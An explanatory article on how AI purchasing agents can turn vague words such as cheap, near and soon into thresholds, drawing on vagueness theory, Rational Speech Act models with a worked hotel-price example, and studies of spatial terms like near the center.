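# How AI purchasing agents interpret vague words such as cheap, nearby and soon

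## Why cheap, near and soon have no fixed threshold

An AI purchasing agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that searches for goods or services, chooses among them and pays on a person's behalf. The buyer writes the request in everyday language, which includes words such as cheap, nearby and soon. Linguists and philosophers call these words vague. People understand them, but no dictionary gives the price below which a hotel is cheap or the number of days within which a delivery counts as soon. The agent has to buy a particular product at a particular price, so before it pays, it must replace the vague word with a number or an equivalent criterion.

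A buyer asks an agent for "a cheap hotel near the center". The agent must decide how low a price counts as cheap, how short a distance counts as near, which hotels to compare, and what to do if no hotel is both cheap and near. It also needs dates, which the buyer left out. The ten invented hotels below, all in the same city, show how much the choice of hotel depends on these decisions.

| Hotel | Price per night (euros) | Distance from the center (km) |
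|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 6.0 |
| B | 65 | 4.5 |
| C | 75 | 3.0 |
| D | 85 | 1.8 |
| E | 95 | 2.2 |
| F | 110 | 1.0 |
| G | 130 | 0.8 |
| H | 160 | 0.5 |
| I | 210 | 0.4 |
| J | 320 | 0.3 |

Ordinary readings of the same request can give different results. An agent that takes cheap to mean at most 80 euros and near to mean within 2 km finds no match. If it raises the price limit to 90 euros, D qualifies, and at 120 euros both D and F do. If it keeps the 120-euro limit but lowers the distance limit to 1 km, only F qualifies.

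### Thresholds and comparison classes

Cheap is a gradable adjective, meaning that it can apply to a greater or lesser degree, as in cheaper, very cheap or too cheap. Soon is an adverb and near, in this request, is a preposition, but they can also be called gradable because we can say sooner and nearer. The threshold is the price, distance or delay at which such a word starts or stops applying in a given situation. For these three words it is a maximum, measured in euros for cheap, kilometers for near, and hours or days for soon. For example, hotel x is cheap if price(x) ≤ θ, where θ (theta) is the threshold in euros. The meaning of cheap determines the "≤", but the value of θ depends on the situation.

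The linguist Christopher Kennedy, in *The Landscape of Vagueness* (2002), illustrates this with the sentence "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive". The sentence is true in a conversation about things named Pathfinder, including compasses and mountain bikes. Among space missions it can be false, since this one was notable for its low cost. Each of these sets is a comparison class, the things against which a speaker judges something. Similarly, Hotel F, at 110 euros, is above the median price of 102.50 euros for all ten hotels, but it is the cheapest of the five within 1 km of the center, where the median is 160 euros.

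The threshold θ remains open even after the comparison class is settled. One natural candidate is the average, which for the ten prices is 130.50 euros, so hotel G at 130 would count as cheap by 50 cents. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, objects that averages are too sharp. People readily accept that one thing can lie just above an average and a nearly identical thing just below it, but they resist calling one expensive and the other not. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara therefore proposed that the price must exceed the average significantly, and Kennedy that it must stand out. Both proposals fit the way people talk better than a plain average does, but neither gives an agent a figure, because "significantly" and "stand out" are vague too.

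The average may also be the wrong standard. Kennedy takes from Fara the example of two dogs, Fido, who is fourteen, and Rover, who is twenty. Both are older than the average dog, but only Rover is old in the sense of having outlived a dog's normal life expectancy. Expectations can also set the standard. A buyer who feared paying 200 euros may well call hotel H cheap at 160. Sometimes the speaker only wants to tell two things apart. A farmer with two thin pigs can call the less thin one "the fat pig", and a buyer who has narrowed the choice to hotels I and J can say "book the cheap one" and mean hotel I, at 210 euros a night.

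Even when the purpose and comparison class are clear, some cases have no clear answer. The course notes *Vague gradable adjectives* use the example of coffee, which is not expensive at $1.50 a pound, is expensive at $20, and is hard to place at $9.25. The $9.25 coffee is a borderline case, meaning that the word neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. In the hotel list, A is clearly cheap and J clearly is not, while E and F are borderline for many buyers. More facts about the hotels do not help, since the agent already knows the prices to the euro. People also draw the line in different places without any of them being wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on vagueness that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old differ on who counts as old, and that people's own height influences whom they call tall. An agent therefore has to estimate a threshold for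 this buyer on this trip, and the average opinion of English speakers is only a starting point.

### The sorites argument

Philosophers have a standard way to show that a vague word has no obvious place for a line. Applied to hotel rooms, it runs like this:

1. A room at 320 euros a night is expensive.
2. If a room at some price is expensive, a room that costs one euro less is expensive too.
3. So a room at 319 euros is expensive, and so is a room at 318 euros.
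4. After 265 steps of this kind, a room at 55 euros is expensive.

The starting claim about hotel J is true and the rule in step 2 sounds harmless, but the conclusion about hotel A is absurd. This is the sorites argument, named after the Greek *soros*, a heap. It is traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BCE and asked when a heap of grain stops being a heap if it loses one grain at a time.

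Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular responses. According to the epistemic theory, a sharp threshold exists but nobody knows where it lies, so the rule in step 2 fails at one unknown euro. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways to draw the line for a vague word. The rule fails somewhere on each of them, but no single place is the right one. Degree theorists hold that "this room is expensive" becomes a little less true with each step, until almost no truth is left after 265 steps. The mathematician Émile Borel held a view close to degree theory in 1907. He thought such questions "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and proposed a smooth probability curve instead of a single cutoff. Later calculations of thresholds are based on the same idea.

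These theories don't provide a number for an agent to use, but the argument does show a drawback of using one. Many booking searches rely on a hard filter, which removes every option above or below a set number. A 100-euro limit keeps a room at 100 euros and drops one at 101. Few buyers who asked for a "cheap" room would think it right to drop the second one, especially if it was next to their arrival station.

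The argument from small steps does not apply to comparatives such as "cheaper". If one room costs 94 euros and another 95, the first is cheaper, but it would be odd to call it "the cheap one". Kennedy makes the same observation about two people who are 1.75 and 1.745 meters tall. A speaker can call the first "the taller one" but not "the tall one", although "the tall one" works if the second person is only 1.5 meters tall.

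Linguists disagree about what this contrast reveals. One group, which includes David Lewis, Sally McConnell-Ginet and Hans Kamp, defines the comparative in terms of the vague word, so that x is taller than y if some way of drawing the line for "tall" puts x above it and y below. Kennedy points out that this requires a usable line between 1.745 and 1.75 meters, which speakers refuse to draw in order to use "the tall one". The other approach starts from a precise relation between things and amounts. "Expensive" links a room to every amount its price reaches, "more expensive than F" supplies 110 euros as the amount to exceed, and the word is vague only when nothing in the sentence supplies an amount. This handles the contrast better, but Kennedy concedes that if the bare adjective really needed an extra element to fix the amount, some language should have a spoken form for that element, and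 linguists know of none that does. An account built on adjectives also doesn't explain why nouns such as "heap" are vague in the same way.

A buyer who wants to be precise can use a comparison. "The cheapest hotel" means A and "cheaper than F" means A to E, so the agent has no threshold to guess. Comparison also helps with the original request. Hotel D is both cheaper and nearer than E, so an agent choosing only on price and distance can rule out E without knowing what the buyer means by cheap or near.

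### Relative and absolute adjectives

Agents have much less trouble with some gradable adjectives, such as full. A buyer who orders "a rental car with a full tank" need not explain how full. Kennedy, partly in work with the linguist Louise McNally, calls full an absolute adjective, a term borrowed from the philosopher Peter Unger. Its threshold is at one end of the scale and mostly doesn't change with context. Flat, straight and closed require the maximum, while open, wet and bent require only some minimal amount, so a door that is barely ajar is open. Expensive and tall are relative adjectives, whose thresholds change with context.

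Several tests separate words like "cheap" and "expensive" from words like "full", "straight" and "bent". "Expensive for a wine glass" is natural, but "full for a wine glass" adds nothing to "full". If one glass of beer is half full and another is two-thirds full, nobody can ask for the second as "the full glass", whereas "the cheap one" can pick out the cheaper of two products. If one rod is straighter than another, the second is not straight, and if one is more bent than another, the first is bent. But if one product is cheaper than another, we can't infer whether either is cheap.

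Kennedy explains the difference by whether a scale has an end. Fullness has one, so "completely full" makes sense and people can coordinate on that end as the meaning of "full" without discussion. Length has no upper end, so "completely long" makes no sense and the threshold for "long" has to come from somewhere else. A competing account attributes the difference to how things in the world are distributed. Many nails are perfectly straight or nearly so, while very long and very short nails are rare, and listeners' guesses about the threshold follow those patterns.

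The distinction has exceptions. People say that a tank is full when it can still take a little more, or that a theater is empty when a handful of people are there. Kennedy treats these as loose uses of words with strict meanings. His account with McNally has more trouble with a sentence about two towels that are both clean, one cleaner than the other. On that account "clean" means maximally clean, so the sentence should be a contradiction. The obvious defense is that the first "clean" is loose talk, but Siu disputes this in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*. For purchases, the two kinds of word still differ in how much people may disagree about them: by a liter or two about a full tank, but by a factor of two about the price of a cheap hotel.

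Near and soon are vague in the same way as cheap. Kennedy lists "near the ocean" among the phrases that can be used in a sorites argument, and "near the center" works too. If a hotel 1 km away is near, one 10 meters farther out must also be near, and 500 such steps lead from F to A. The same argument applies to a parcel that should arrive soon, with steps of an hour. Experiments are needed to find out what distances people actually accept as near and what waits they accept as soon.

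### Ambiguity and missing information

Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity, which is when a word has more than one meaning. "A hotel near the bank" may refer to a river or to a branch where the buyer has an appointment, and a hotel that suits one reading may be useless on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), borderline cases are the general hallmark of vagueness, and an ambiguous word need not have any. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, since a vague word allows many precise readings. The disagreement is largely about labels. Both works treat the meanings of an ambiguous word like "bat" as distinct, and the Open Encyclopedia notes that the precise readings of a vague word lie close together. Two such readings of "cheap" are "at most 100 euros" and "at most 101 euros".

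Information can also be missing. The buyer in the example gave no dates, which is different from describing them in vague or ambiguous words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this underspecification, and gives the example of a person who orders filet mignon without specifying whether it should be cooked or raw. The setting shows which one is meant, since customers expect cooked steak in a restaurant and raw steak at the butcher's. The setting of a hotel booking doesn't supply the dates, unless the agent can see the buyer's calendar or a flight ticket.

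These differences affect what an agent can learn by asking. The buyer knows the dates and which bank they mean, so they can answer at once. But they may have no figure in mind for "cheap", and a number given on the spot may be more exact than their actual preference. Someone who answers "100 euros", for example, might still be glad to hear of a better room at 105. If the agent's guess about "cheap" is slightly wrong, the buyer may pay a few euros more or walk further, while a wrong guess about the dates makes the booking worthless.

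### What an agent can do with a vague word

Faced with "cheap" and the ten hotels, an agent has four options:

- It can set a threshold silently. With 100 euros for cheap and 2 km for near, it books D and sends a confirmation.
- It can set the same threshold and say so, for instance by adding that it took cheap to mean at most 100 euros a night and near to mean within 2 km.
- It can rank the hotels without a threshold. Cheapest first puts A on top, 6 km out; nearest first puts J on top, at 320 euros. A ranking that mixes the two needs some rate of exchange between euros and kilometers, and there are several ways to build one into a search.
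- It can ask a clarifying question, one that it puts to the buyer before it acts, to learn what the request left open. "How much do you want to spend per night?" is the obvious one here.

An agent can also ask about some details and state its assumptions about others. In one message, it might ask for the dates, which it can't guess, and say that it will take "cheap" to mean at most 100 euros and "near" to mean within 2 km unless the buyer objects.

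## How a listener infers what counts as expensive

Someone who hears "the hotel was expensive" learns something about the price, even though the speaker gave no figure and the two of them never agreed on a threshold. In 2013 Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical model of how a listener does this. The listener starts with a rough idea of what hotels cost and how people choose their words. From the word "expensive" they then infer, at the same time, what this hotel cost and how much a hotel has to cost before this speaker would call it expensive. "Cheap" works the same way with the scale reversed.

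The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act family, in which listeners reason about speakers and speakers about listeners. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain the idea with a game in which a speaker can use only one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If the speaker says "blue", the word literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Lassiter and Goodman apply this reasoning to words whose literal meaning lacks a threshold.

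### The three formulas

In the formulas below, p is the price of the hotel, θ is the threshold and u is what the speaker says. P(p) is the prior probability of price p, which is how likely the listener thinks that price is before the speaker says anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. In the simplest version, the speaker can only say the word or say nothing.

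The literal listener takes the word at face value and knows the threshold:

L₀(p | u, θ) ∝ P(p) × (1 if u is true of p, otherwise 0)

This imaginary listener rules out every price for which the word would be false. For example, if the threshold for "cheap" is 100 euros and the speaker says "cheap", the listener rules out all prices above 100 euros and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

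The speaker knows both the price and the threshold, and chooses what to say:

S₁(u | p, θ) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(p | u, θ) − C(u)))

L₀ is the probability the literal listener gives to the true price after hearing u, so the speaker prefers utterances that raise it. C(u) is the cost of an utterance, roughly the effort of producing it. Silence has zero cost and is never false. The number α (alpha) is the speaker's rationality. A speaker with a low α often picks the less useful option, but as α grows, they pick the more useful one almost every time. The speaker never uses a word that is false of the price, because L₀ is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

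The pragmatic listener stands for a real person, who also considers why the speaker chose the word:

L₁(p, θ | u) ∝ P(p) × P(θ) × S₁(u | p, θ)

This listener considers every combination of price and threshold and works out how likely a speaker would be to say the word in each case. A combination gets a high probability if the price is common and the word would have been worth saying. Lassiter and Goodman make P(θ), the prior probability of a threshold, uniform, so all thresholds start out equally likely. Summing the results over all thresholds gives the listener's beliefs about the price, and summing them over all prices gives the beliefs about the threshold.

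The linguists Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, describe how a listener interprets a salesperson who calls a garden pole "long". A threshold that made 75% of poles long would make the word convey too little, and one that made only 1% long would make it convey too much, so the listener gives both a low probability. The listener therefore takes "long" to mean something close to "significantly longer than the average pole". Fara had put "significantly" into the meaning of such words, but here it follows from assumptions about how people communicate.

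### A worked example with three prices

Suppose a hotel can cost 60, 100 or 200 euros, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The threshold for cheap is also 60, 100 or 200 euros, with equal probability, and a price is cheap if it is at or below the threshold. The speaker's rationality parameter is 1, and there is no penalty for using the word. The speaker says "cheap".

| Threshold | Literal listener: 60 | Literal listener: 100 | Literal listener: 200 | Speaker's probability of saying "cheap" when it is true |
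|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.588 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.500 |

With a threshold of 60, only the 60-euro price is cheap, so hearing "cheap" makes the literal listener certain that the price is 60 euros. With a threshold of 100, the remaining probabilities rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.29 and 0.71. With a threshold of 200, every price is cheap, so the word doesn't change the probabilities.

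The speaker compares these numbers with the effect of silence, which leaves the listener with the prior. If the price and the threshold are both 60, the listener gives the true price a probability of 1 after hearing "cheap" and 0.2 after silence, so the speaker says "cheap" with probability 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.833. If the threshold is 200, "cheap" and silence are equally informative, and the speaker chooses each with probability 0.5.

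The pragmatic listener multiplies the prior of each price by the prior of each threshold and by the speaker's probability, and adds up over the thresholds:

- 60 euros: 0.2 × 1/3 × (0.833 + 0.588 + 0.500) = 0.128
- 100 euros: 0.5 × 1/3 × (0 + 0.588 + 0.500) = 0.181
- 200 euros: 0.3 × 1/3 × (0 + 0 + 0.500) = 0.050

The three results add up to 0.359, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.36, 0.50 and 0.14. After hearing "cheap", the listener raises the probability of 60 euros from 0.20 to 0.36 and lowers that of 200 euros from 0.30 to 0.14. The expected price falls from 122 euros to about 100.

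Adding up the same products by threshold gives 0.15 for a threshold of 60, 0.38 for 100 and 0.46 for 200. So the listener still thinks it fairly likely that this speaker would call even the 200-euro hotel cheap, which isn't how most people use the word.

The order of the steps matters too. If the literal listener did not know the threshold and averaged over the three possibilities, the pragmatic listener would end up with 0.25 for 60 euros and 0.21 for 200, and would learn much less about the price from "cheap". Lassiter and Goodman avoid this by leaving the threshold open until the last step.

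### What rationality, cost and prices change

| Rationality | Cost of saying "cheap" | 60 euros | 100 euros | 200 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the word) | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Higher rationality alone changes little. With a threshold of 200, "cheap" and silence are equally useful, so even a perfectly rational speaker has no reason to prefer either, and the listener can't rule that threshold out. Adding a cost for saying the word breaks the tie. At a cost of 1, "cheap" is only worth saying if it multiplies the literal listener's probability of the true price by at least 2.7, so it must be true of no more than about 37% of hotels. Only the threshold of 60 meets this condition in the example. A speaker with a rationality of 4 then says "cheap" 92% of the time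 if the threshold is 60, 7% of the time if it is 100 and 2% of the time if it is 200. Hearing the word is now strong evidence that the threshold is low, and therefore that the price is low.

The listener's prior over prices matters as much as these settings do. In a more expensive city, 60, 100 and 200 euros might have prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. With rationality 1 and no cost, "cheap" raises the probability of 100 euros from 0.25 to 0.41 and lowers that of 200 from 0.70 to 0.45, so 200 is still the most likely price. *Fixing free parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook on these models, gives price distributions for coffee makers, headphones, sweaters, laptops and watches. The most common laptop price in it is around 625 dollars and the most common watch price around 175, so a listener who hears "expensive" infers different prices for the two products, even though the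 word means the same thing for both.

The listener also has to know the comparison class, which here is the set of prices to use. The same chapter presents a 2017 extension by Tessler and colleagues that adds the comparison class as a third unknown. If a speaker calls a basketball player tall, the listener probably takes it to mean tall compared with people in general. If the speaker calls a gymnast tall, the listener more likely concludes that the gymnast is tall for a gymnast but short compared with people in general. For a soccer player, either reading is plausible. The listener decides by weighing what they know about heights in the group and in the population.

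### Statistical rules for tall

The model assumes that people's thresholds shift with the spread of whatever they are comparing. Even young children seem to use words this way. In *Compositionality and statistics in adjective acquisition*, Barner and Snedeker (2008) asked 4-year-olds to pick out the tall and the short ones from nine unfamiliar objects called "pimwits", 1 to 9 inches high. When the experimenters altered the set, the children's choices changed.

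In *How Tall Is Tall?*, Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues (2009) looked for the rule adults use to make such choices. They showed each of 181 adults one set of rectangular pimwits in mixed-up order and asked which ones were tall. The sets had different distributions of heights. For each of nine candidate rules, they compared the predicted probability that an item is tall with the share of adults who picked it. An average error of 0 would be a perfect match.

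| An item is tall if it... | Average error |
|---|---|
| is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean | 0.094 |
| is in the top k% of the range between the lowest and highest item | 0.098 |
| belongs to the same cluster of heights as the tallest item | 0.098 |
| is among the tallest k% of items, counting each height once | 0.116 |
| is among the tallest k% of items | 0.124 |
| is among the tallest k items, counting each height once | 0.162 |
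| is among the tallest k items | 0.181 |
| is above the biggest gap in heights | 0.251 |
| is taller than a fixed height | 0.283 |

A fixed height threshold did worst, as one would expect if the threshold depends on context. The rule "the tallest k%" did almost as well as the best rules on average, but it picked far too many items in some sets and far too few in others, so no single value of k could fix this.

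The top three were too close to separate, so Schmidt and colleagues ran a second experiment with 107 adults and six new sets, in which many items were well above the mean. Half of the sets had a middle group that people weren't sure about. The standard-deviation rule failed here because its best overall setting, 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, classed every item in the middle group as certainly tall. A setting of 1.0 suited the new sets better but did poorly on the full collection.

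The range rule fit the data well. It sets the threshold at T = Max − k × (Max − Min), where Max and Min are the highest and lowest values in the set. The best fit over both experiments was k = 29%, with a noise parameter of 0.05 that blurs the threshold slightly. If the shortest item is 10 cm high and the tallest 110 cm, the threshold for tall is 110 − 0.29 × 100 = 81 cm. Measured up from the lowest value instead, the same rule can set a maximum price for cheap. The cluster rule did about equally well, and Schmidt and colleagues did not choose between them. The range rule has two free parameters to the cluster rule's four, but it gave some clearly short items a small chance of being tall, and no participant called any of those tall.

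A drawback of the range rule is that it uses only the two extremes. If someone adds a 310 cm item to the set above, the threshold jumps from 81 to 223 cm, and the 110 cm item no longer counts as tall.

The rule also needs some variation, since people differ. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019) used it in *Is the Red Square Big?* to label shapes as big or small in computer-generated pictures. For each picture they drew a new k from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.066, so about 95% of values fell between 0.16 and 0.42. In the set from 10 to 110 cm, that range puts the threshold between 68 and 94 cm. They assumed that a rule for "tall" holds for every gradable adjective, a question that Schmidt and colleagues had left to future work. Neither team tested prices.

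All this assumes that people use thresholds. They might instead compare a thing with typical examples, and call a person old if their age is closer to that of a typical old person than to that of a typical young one. *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives* (Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2024) tested both ideas on 98 people and four pairs of words: short and tall, young and old, slow and fast, cold and warm. Participants first judged particular cases, such as whether a person of 66 is old, and then stated their own thresholds and typical values. Both kinds of number predicted the judgments well, and thresholds did slightly better. Johnson and colleagues note that they relied on descriptive statistics and visual inspection, so the small advantage is tentative. It matters more, for an agent that might ask its buyer for a limit, that the figures people gave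 matched their own judgments fairly well. This may not hold for prices, because age and temperature are more familiar than hotel rates in a foreign city.

### Testing the Bayesian model against people's expectations

Earlier tests of the Lassiter-Goodman model used made-up priors, but Xiang and colleagues measured the priors instead. They made 48 sets of five pictures, in which an object such as a candle or a drawn cylinder varied in one respect, for instance height. In the first experiment, 97 people saw each set and answered "Which of these is the most likely?", a question that deliberately contained no adjective. The share of people who chose each picture served as the prior.

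The second experiment measured when people consider a word true. In it, 116 other people read a sentence such as "It is tall" and ticked every picture that it appropriately described. The third measured what people learn from hearing the word. Its 135 participants read that a speaker had seen, say, a candle and that it was tall, and guessed which of the five candles it was. The researchers fed the measured priors into the Lassiter-Goodman model and into a rival model that Qing and Franke published in 2014. In the rival model, the community has already settled on the thresholds that make communication succeed most often, so the listener doesn't work out the threshold during the conversation.

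The table gives R² for each model, the share of the variation in people's answers that it accounts for.

| Adjectives | Lassiter-Goodman: is it true? | Lassiter-Goodman: which one? | Qing-Franke: is it true? | Qing-Franke: which one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Maximum (full, straight) | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Minimum (bent, open) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
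| Relative (tall, big) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Overall, both models predict what people learn from a word better than they predict when people call it true. The Lassiter-Goodman model's truth predictions are worst for maximum adjectives. People mostly reserved "straight" for the straightest object, while the model allowed it for objects lower on the scale, as if it were a relative adjective like "tall". The model's lowest figure, 0.55, is for predicting what people learn from minimum adjectives such as "bent". For relative adjectives, which include "cheap" and "expensive", the model predicts truth judgments (0.82) better than what people learn (0.69). The weakness that Xiang and colleagues emphasize is therefore mostly with absolute adjectives. However, none of the words tested was about price, and a scale of five pictures is coarse.

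The results also depend on how researchers ask people about their expectations. Xiang and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a slider, on which participants rated how likely each of the five objects was. After excluding careless participants, they found that the answers of the remaining 40 gave almost flat priors, with all five objects about equally likely. With these priors, neither model reproduced the differences between the types of adjective. They left open why the slider gave such different answers. An agent can take its prior from current hotel rates, but these may differ from the prices the buyer expects.

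Researchers have no independent way to set rationality and cost either. Xiang and colleagues observe that no theory fully predicts the cost of an utterance, and tried 110 combinations of the two settings. For the guesses about objects, R² for the Lassiter-Goodman model ranged from 0.26 to 0.81 across these combinations. The table uses a rationality of 3 and a cost of 2, which was among the best. With those values, the listener in the worked example would give the 60-euro hotel a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.36 at a rationality of 1 and no cost. A researcher can choose the settings by fitting them to people's answers, but an agent with one sentence from one buyer has no such data.

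### Descriptions and requests

The formulas describe a speaker who knows the price of a particular hotel and wants the listener to know it too, as in "this hotel is cheap." They don't fit "book me a cheap hotel," because the buyer has no particular hotel in mind and so has no price to convey. The agent can already see all the prices, but it doesn't know how much this buyer is willing to pay or what they would give up to pay less.

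The difference affects which room the agent books. In the worked example, the most likely price after "cheap" is 100 euros, with a probability of 0.50. That is a sensible guess about a hotel someone else has already stayed in. But an agent that treated it as an instruction would book the 100-euro room over the 60-euro one, although a buyer who asked for something cheap would presumably prefer the lower price if the rooms were otherwise alike. This doesn't mean the agent should always take the lowest price, because a buyer who wanted that could have said "the cheapest hotel", just as the speaker in the game could have said "circle".

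The estimated threshold is still somewhat useful to an agent because it shows how likely a price is to count as cheap. But the speaker in the model weighs only how well the words inform the listener and how much effort they take. The formulas don't represent how much the buyer minds paying ten euros more or walking another kilometer. Scontras and colleagues point to extensions in which speakers have motives other than passing on information. A model of requests would need something similar, in which the agent infers the buyer's preferences.

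The model also uses the same prior for the speaker and the listener. If a buyer remembers the prices of a few years ago, when 60, 100 and 200 euros had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but the agent uses today's probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, they interpret the same word differently. The agent may then offer a 200-euro room as cheap to a buyer who meant 100 euros at most.

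## What people mean by near the center and soon

A hotel room has one price, but its distance from the center depends on where the center is. The list of ten hotels gives every distance from a single point, but people usually think of a city's center as an area, and they disagree about where it ends. An agent looking for a hotel "near the center" therefore has to decide how far the center extends and how far from it a hotel can be.

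### Where the center is

Montello, Goodchild and colleagues (2003), in *Where's downtown?*, asked people to mark a city's downtown on a map. They wanted geographic databases to handle requests with vague words such as "downtown" and "near". Most earlier work had focused on the mathematics and software, so they used behavioral science methods to find out which area people mean.

Such drawings also show how much people agree. A researcher can overlay them and count how many people included each street. Suppose 100 people draw the center of the city in the hotel example, and 98 of them include hotel J, 70 include H and 25 include F. J is then clearly in the center, while H and F are borderline. An agent can treat the counts as probabilities. A single line on the map serves almost everyone if the drawings nearly coincide, but it is wrong for many people if they differ widely.

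Even when buyers agree that near means within 2 km, which hotels are near the center depends on how large they think the center is. Hotel E is 2.2 km from the central point, so it doesn't qualify if the distance is measured from there. For a buyer who thinks of the center as a circle with a radius of 500 meters, E is 1.7 km from the edge and qualifies. For a buyer whose center has a radius of 1 km, hotel C also qualifies, at exactly 2 km from the edge, and hotels F to J are inside the center.

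### Scale, landmark and means of travel

*Towards Geocoding Spatial Expressions*, a 2019 paper on locating places from descriptions, compares "a country near Mexico" with "a city near Columbus". No single distance fits both phrases, because countries are much larger and farther apart than cities. The paper also describes two ways to answer a search for "beaches near Dayton". A system can return every beach within a set distance, which may produce an empty list, or it can return the closest few, however far away they are. For the hotel request, the three closest hotels are J, I and H, and the cheapest of them costs 160 euros.

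What counts as near also depends on how people travel. *Exploring Spatial Representations in the Historical Lake District Texts* (2024) used a language model to collect statements about which places lie near which others in old writing about the English Lake District. In most cases the two places were close together, but the researchers note that a text may also describe a place as near when it is more than two or three hours' walk away, depending on how people traveled. They had to look up distances in unclear cases when they checked the model's output.

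A buyer's means of travel can have the same effect on a hotel search. A buyer walking at 5 km an hour covers 1.25 km in 15 minutes, so a 15-minute limit selects hotels F to J. A buyer cycling at 15 km an hour covers 3.75 km in that time, which adds C, D and E. Straight-line distance can make a hotel seem quicker to reach than it is if a river lies between it and the center, or slower if a metro station is next door.

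People also differ in what they mean by a spatial word, even when scale and travel are the same. *Acquiring approximate spatial representations of spatial relations* describes an early system that learned what a user meant by such a word from yes/no answers alone. The results varied significantly between users and between words.

### Search radius

Most map searches turn "near" into a radius around the landmark. Chen, Vasardani and Winter (2017), in *Geo-referencing Places from Everyday Natural Language Place Descriptions*, made the radius depend on circumstances. Their program works out which place on a map a speaker means, for example when a caller asks for an ambulance to a courtyard beside a clock tower. They calculate the radius d as

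d = α + β × area(landmark) + γ × area(surroundings)

Here α is a fixed minimum distance, and β and γ control how much the radius grows with the size of the landmark and of the surrounding area. The program finds the surrounding area by grouping the places that the description mentions and drawing the smallest box around them. The radius is therefore longer for a description of a whole city than for a description of a campus.

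In an invented example, α is 0.5 km, β adds 0.1 km for each square kilometer of landmark, and γ adds 0.01 km for each square kilometer of surroundings. In a city of 100 km² with a center of 1 km², the radius is 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.6 km, measured from the edge of the center. If the center is a circle, its own radius is 0.56 km, so the search reaches 2.16 km from the central point, which includes hotel D but misses E by 40 meters. If the map stores the center as a point, the landmark has no area, so the radius falls to 1.5 km and the search excludes D as well for the same request.

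Chen and colleagues tested their program on descriptions of a university campus, of Melbourne and of Santa Fe. They tried different values for the three constants, but none made the program significantly more accurate. They suggest that the test data partly explain this. The maps stored many landmarks as points, so β had no effect on them, and in two of the three data sets all the landmarks shared the same surroundings, so γ had no effect there. The tests therefore do not show whether a radius that adapts to landmark and scale works better than a fixed one. Chen and colleagues call the choice of distance for "near" an unsolved problem. They also cite a 2005 study by Fu and colleagues, which gave each type of place its own radius.

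A wide radius is more likely to contain the place the speaker means, but it also lets in more wrong ones. In the tests, for places that speakers did not call by their official names, the search area contained the right place in 83% of cases on the campus, 81% in Melbourne and 68% in Santa Fe, but the program picked it in only 43%, 31% and 23%. These areas combine "near" with other relations, such as "north of" and "inside", so the errors are not all due to "near".

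A shopping agent faces the same trade-off with different consequences. If its search radius is too small, the buyer never learns about a hotel they would have liked. If the radius is too large, the buyer can skip the distant hotels when the agent only shows a list, but may end up with a room far from the center when the agent books without showing one.

Some systems use fixed distances for vague words. *SPOT* (Khellaf, Schlicht and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle built for journalists who want to find out where a photo was taken. A journalist describes the scene, and the tool looks for matching spots in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. Its language model learned to replace "next to" with 50 meters, "close to" with 150 meters and "nearby" with 2,000 meters, whatever the landmark.

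By these definitions, no hotel in the list is "close to" the center, since even the nearest, J, is 300 meters away. Six hotels (D, F, G, H, I and J) are "nearby". Few buyers would expect such similar words to give such different results. The distances suit photographs of street scenes better than trips, so a company would have to change them for a hotel search. The model that Khellaf and colleagues chose for the tool got only 48% of the relations between objects right on 195 real queries from journalists and fact-checkers. That figure covers exact distances and phrases such as "a fountain within a park" as well as vague words.

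A system called GeoDialogue instead settles the distance in conversation. According to *Communicating vague spatial concepts in human GIS interactions* (2003), it plans which facts about the situation it needs to exchange with the user, and uses direct feedback for what the user cannot easily put into words. Haas and Riezler collected 2,380 questions with matching database queries and trained a program that turns "nearby" or "in walking distance" into an area on an interactive map.

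Language models have no such built-in distance, and what they treat as close depends on the form of the question. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models judge whether places are close or far apart. The researchers defined the correct answer by the median distance between the places in their data, not by asking people. When the models had to choose among three named local districts in the UK, all of them put the line between close and far at 92 to 94% of the median. Yes/no questions gave a different pattern.

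The researchers attribute the match with the median to the three named districts, which show the model what distances are typical, rather than to better spatial understanding. For places in the United States, where the scale was 1,637 km, the smallest models did no better than chance on yes/no questions, and larger ones did somewhat better. A hotel agent may similarly judge distance by the hotels it is shown. If its search returns only hotels within 1 km of the center, it may call the farthest one far, even though a buyer could walk from there to the center in 12 minutes.

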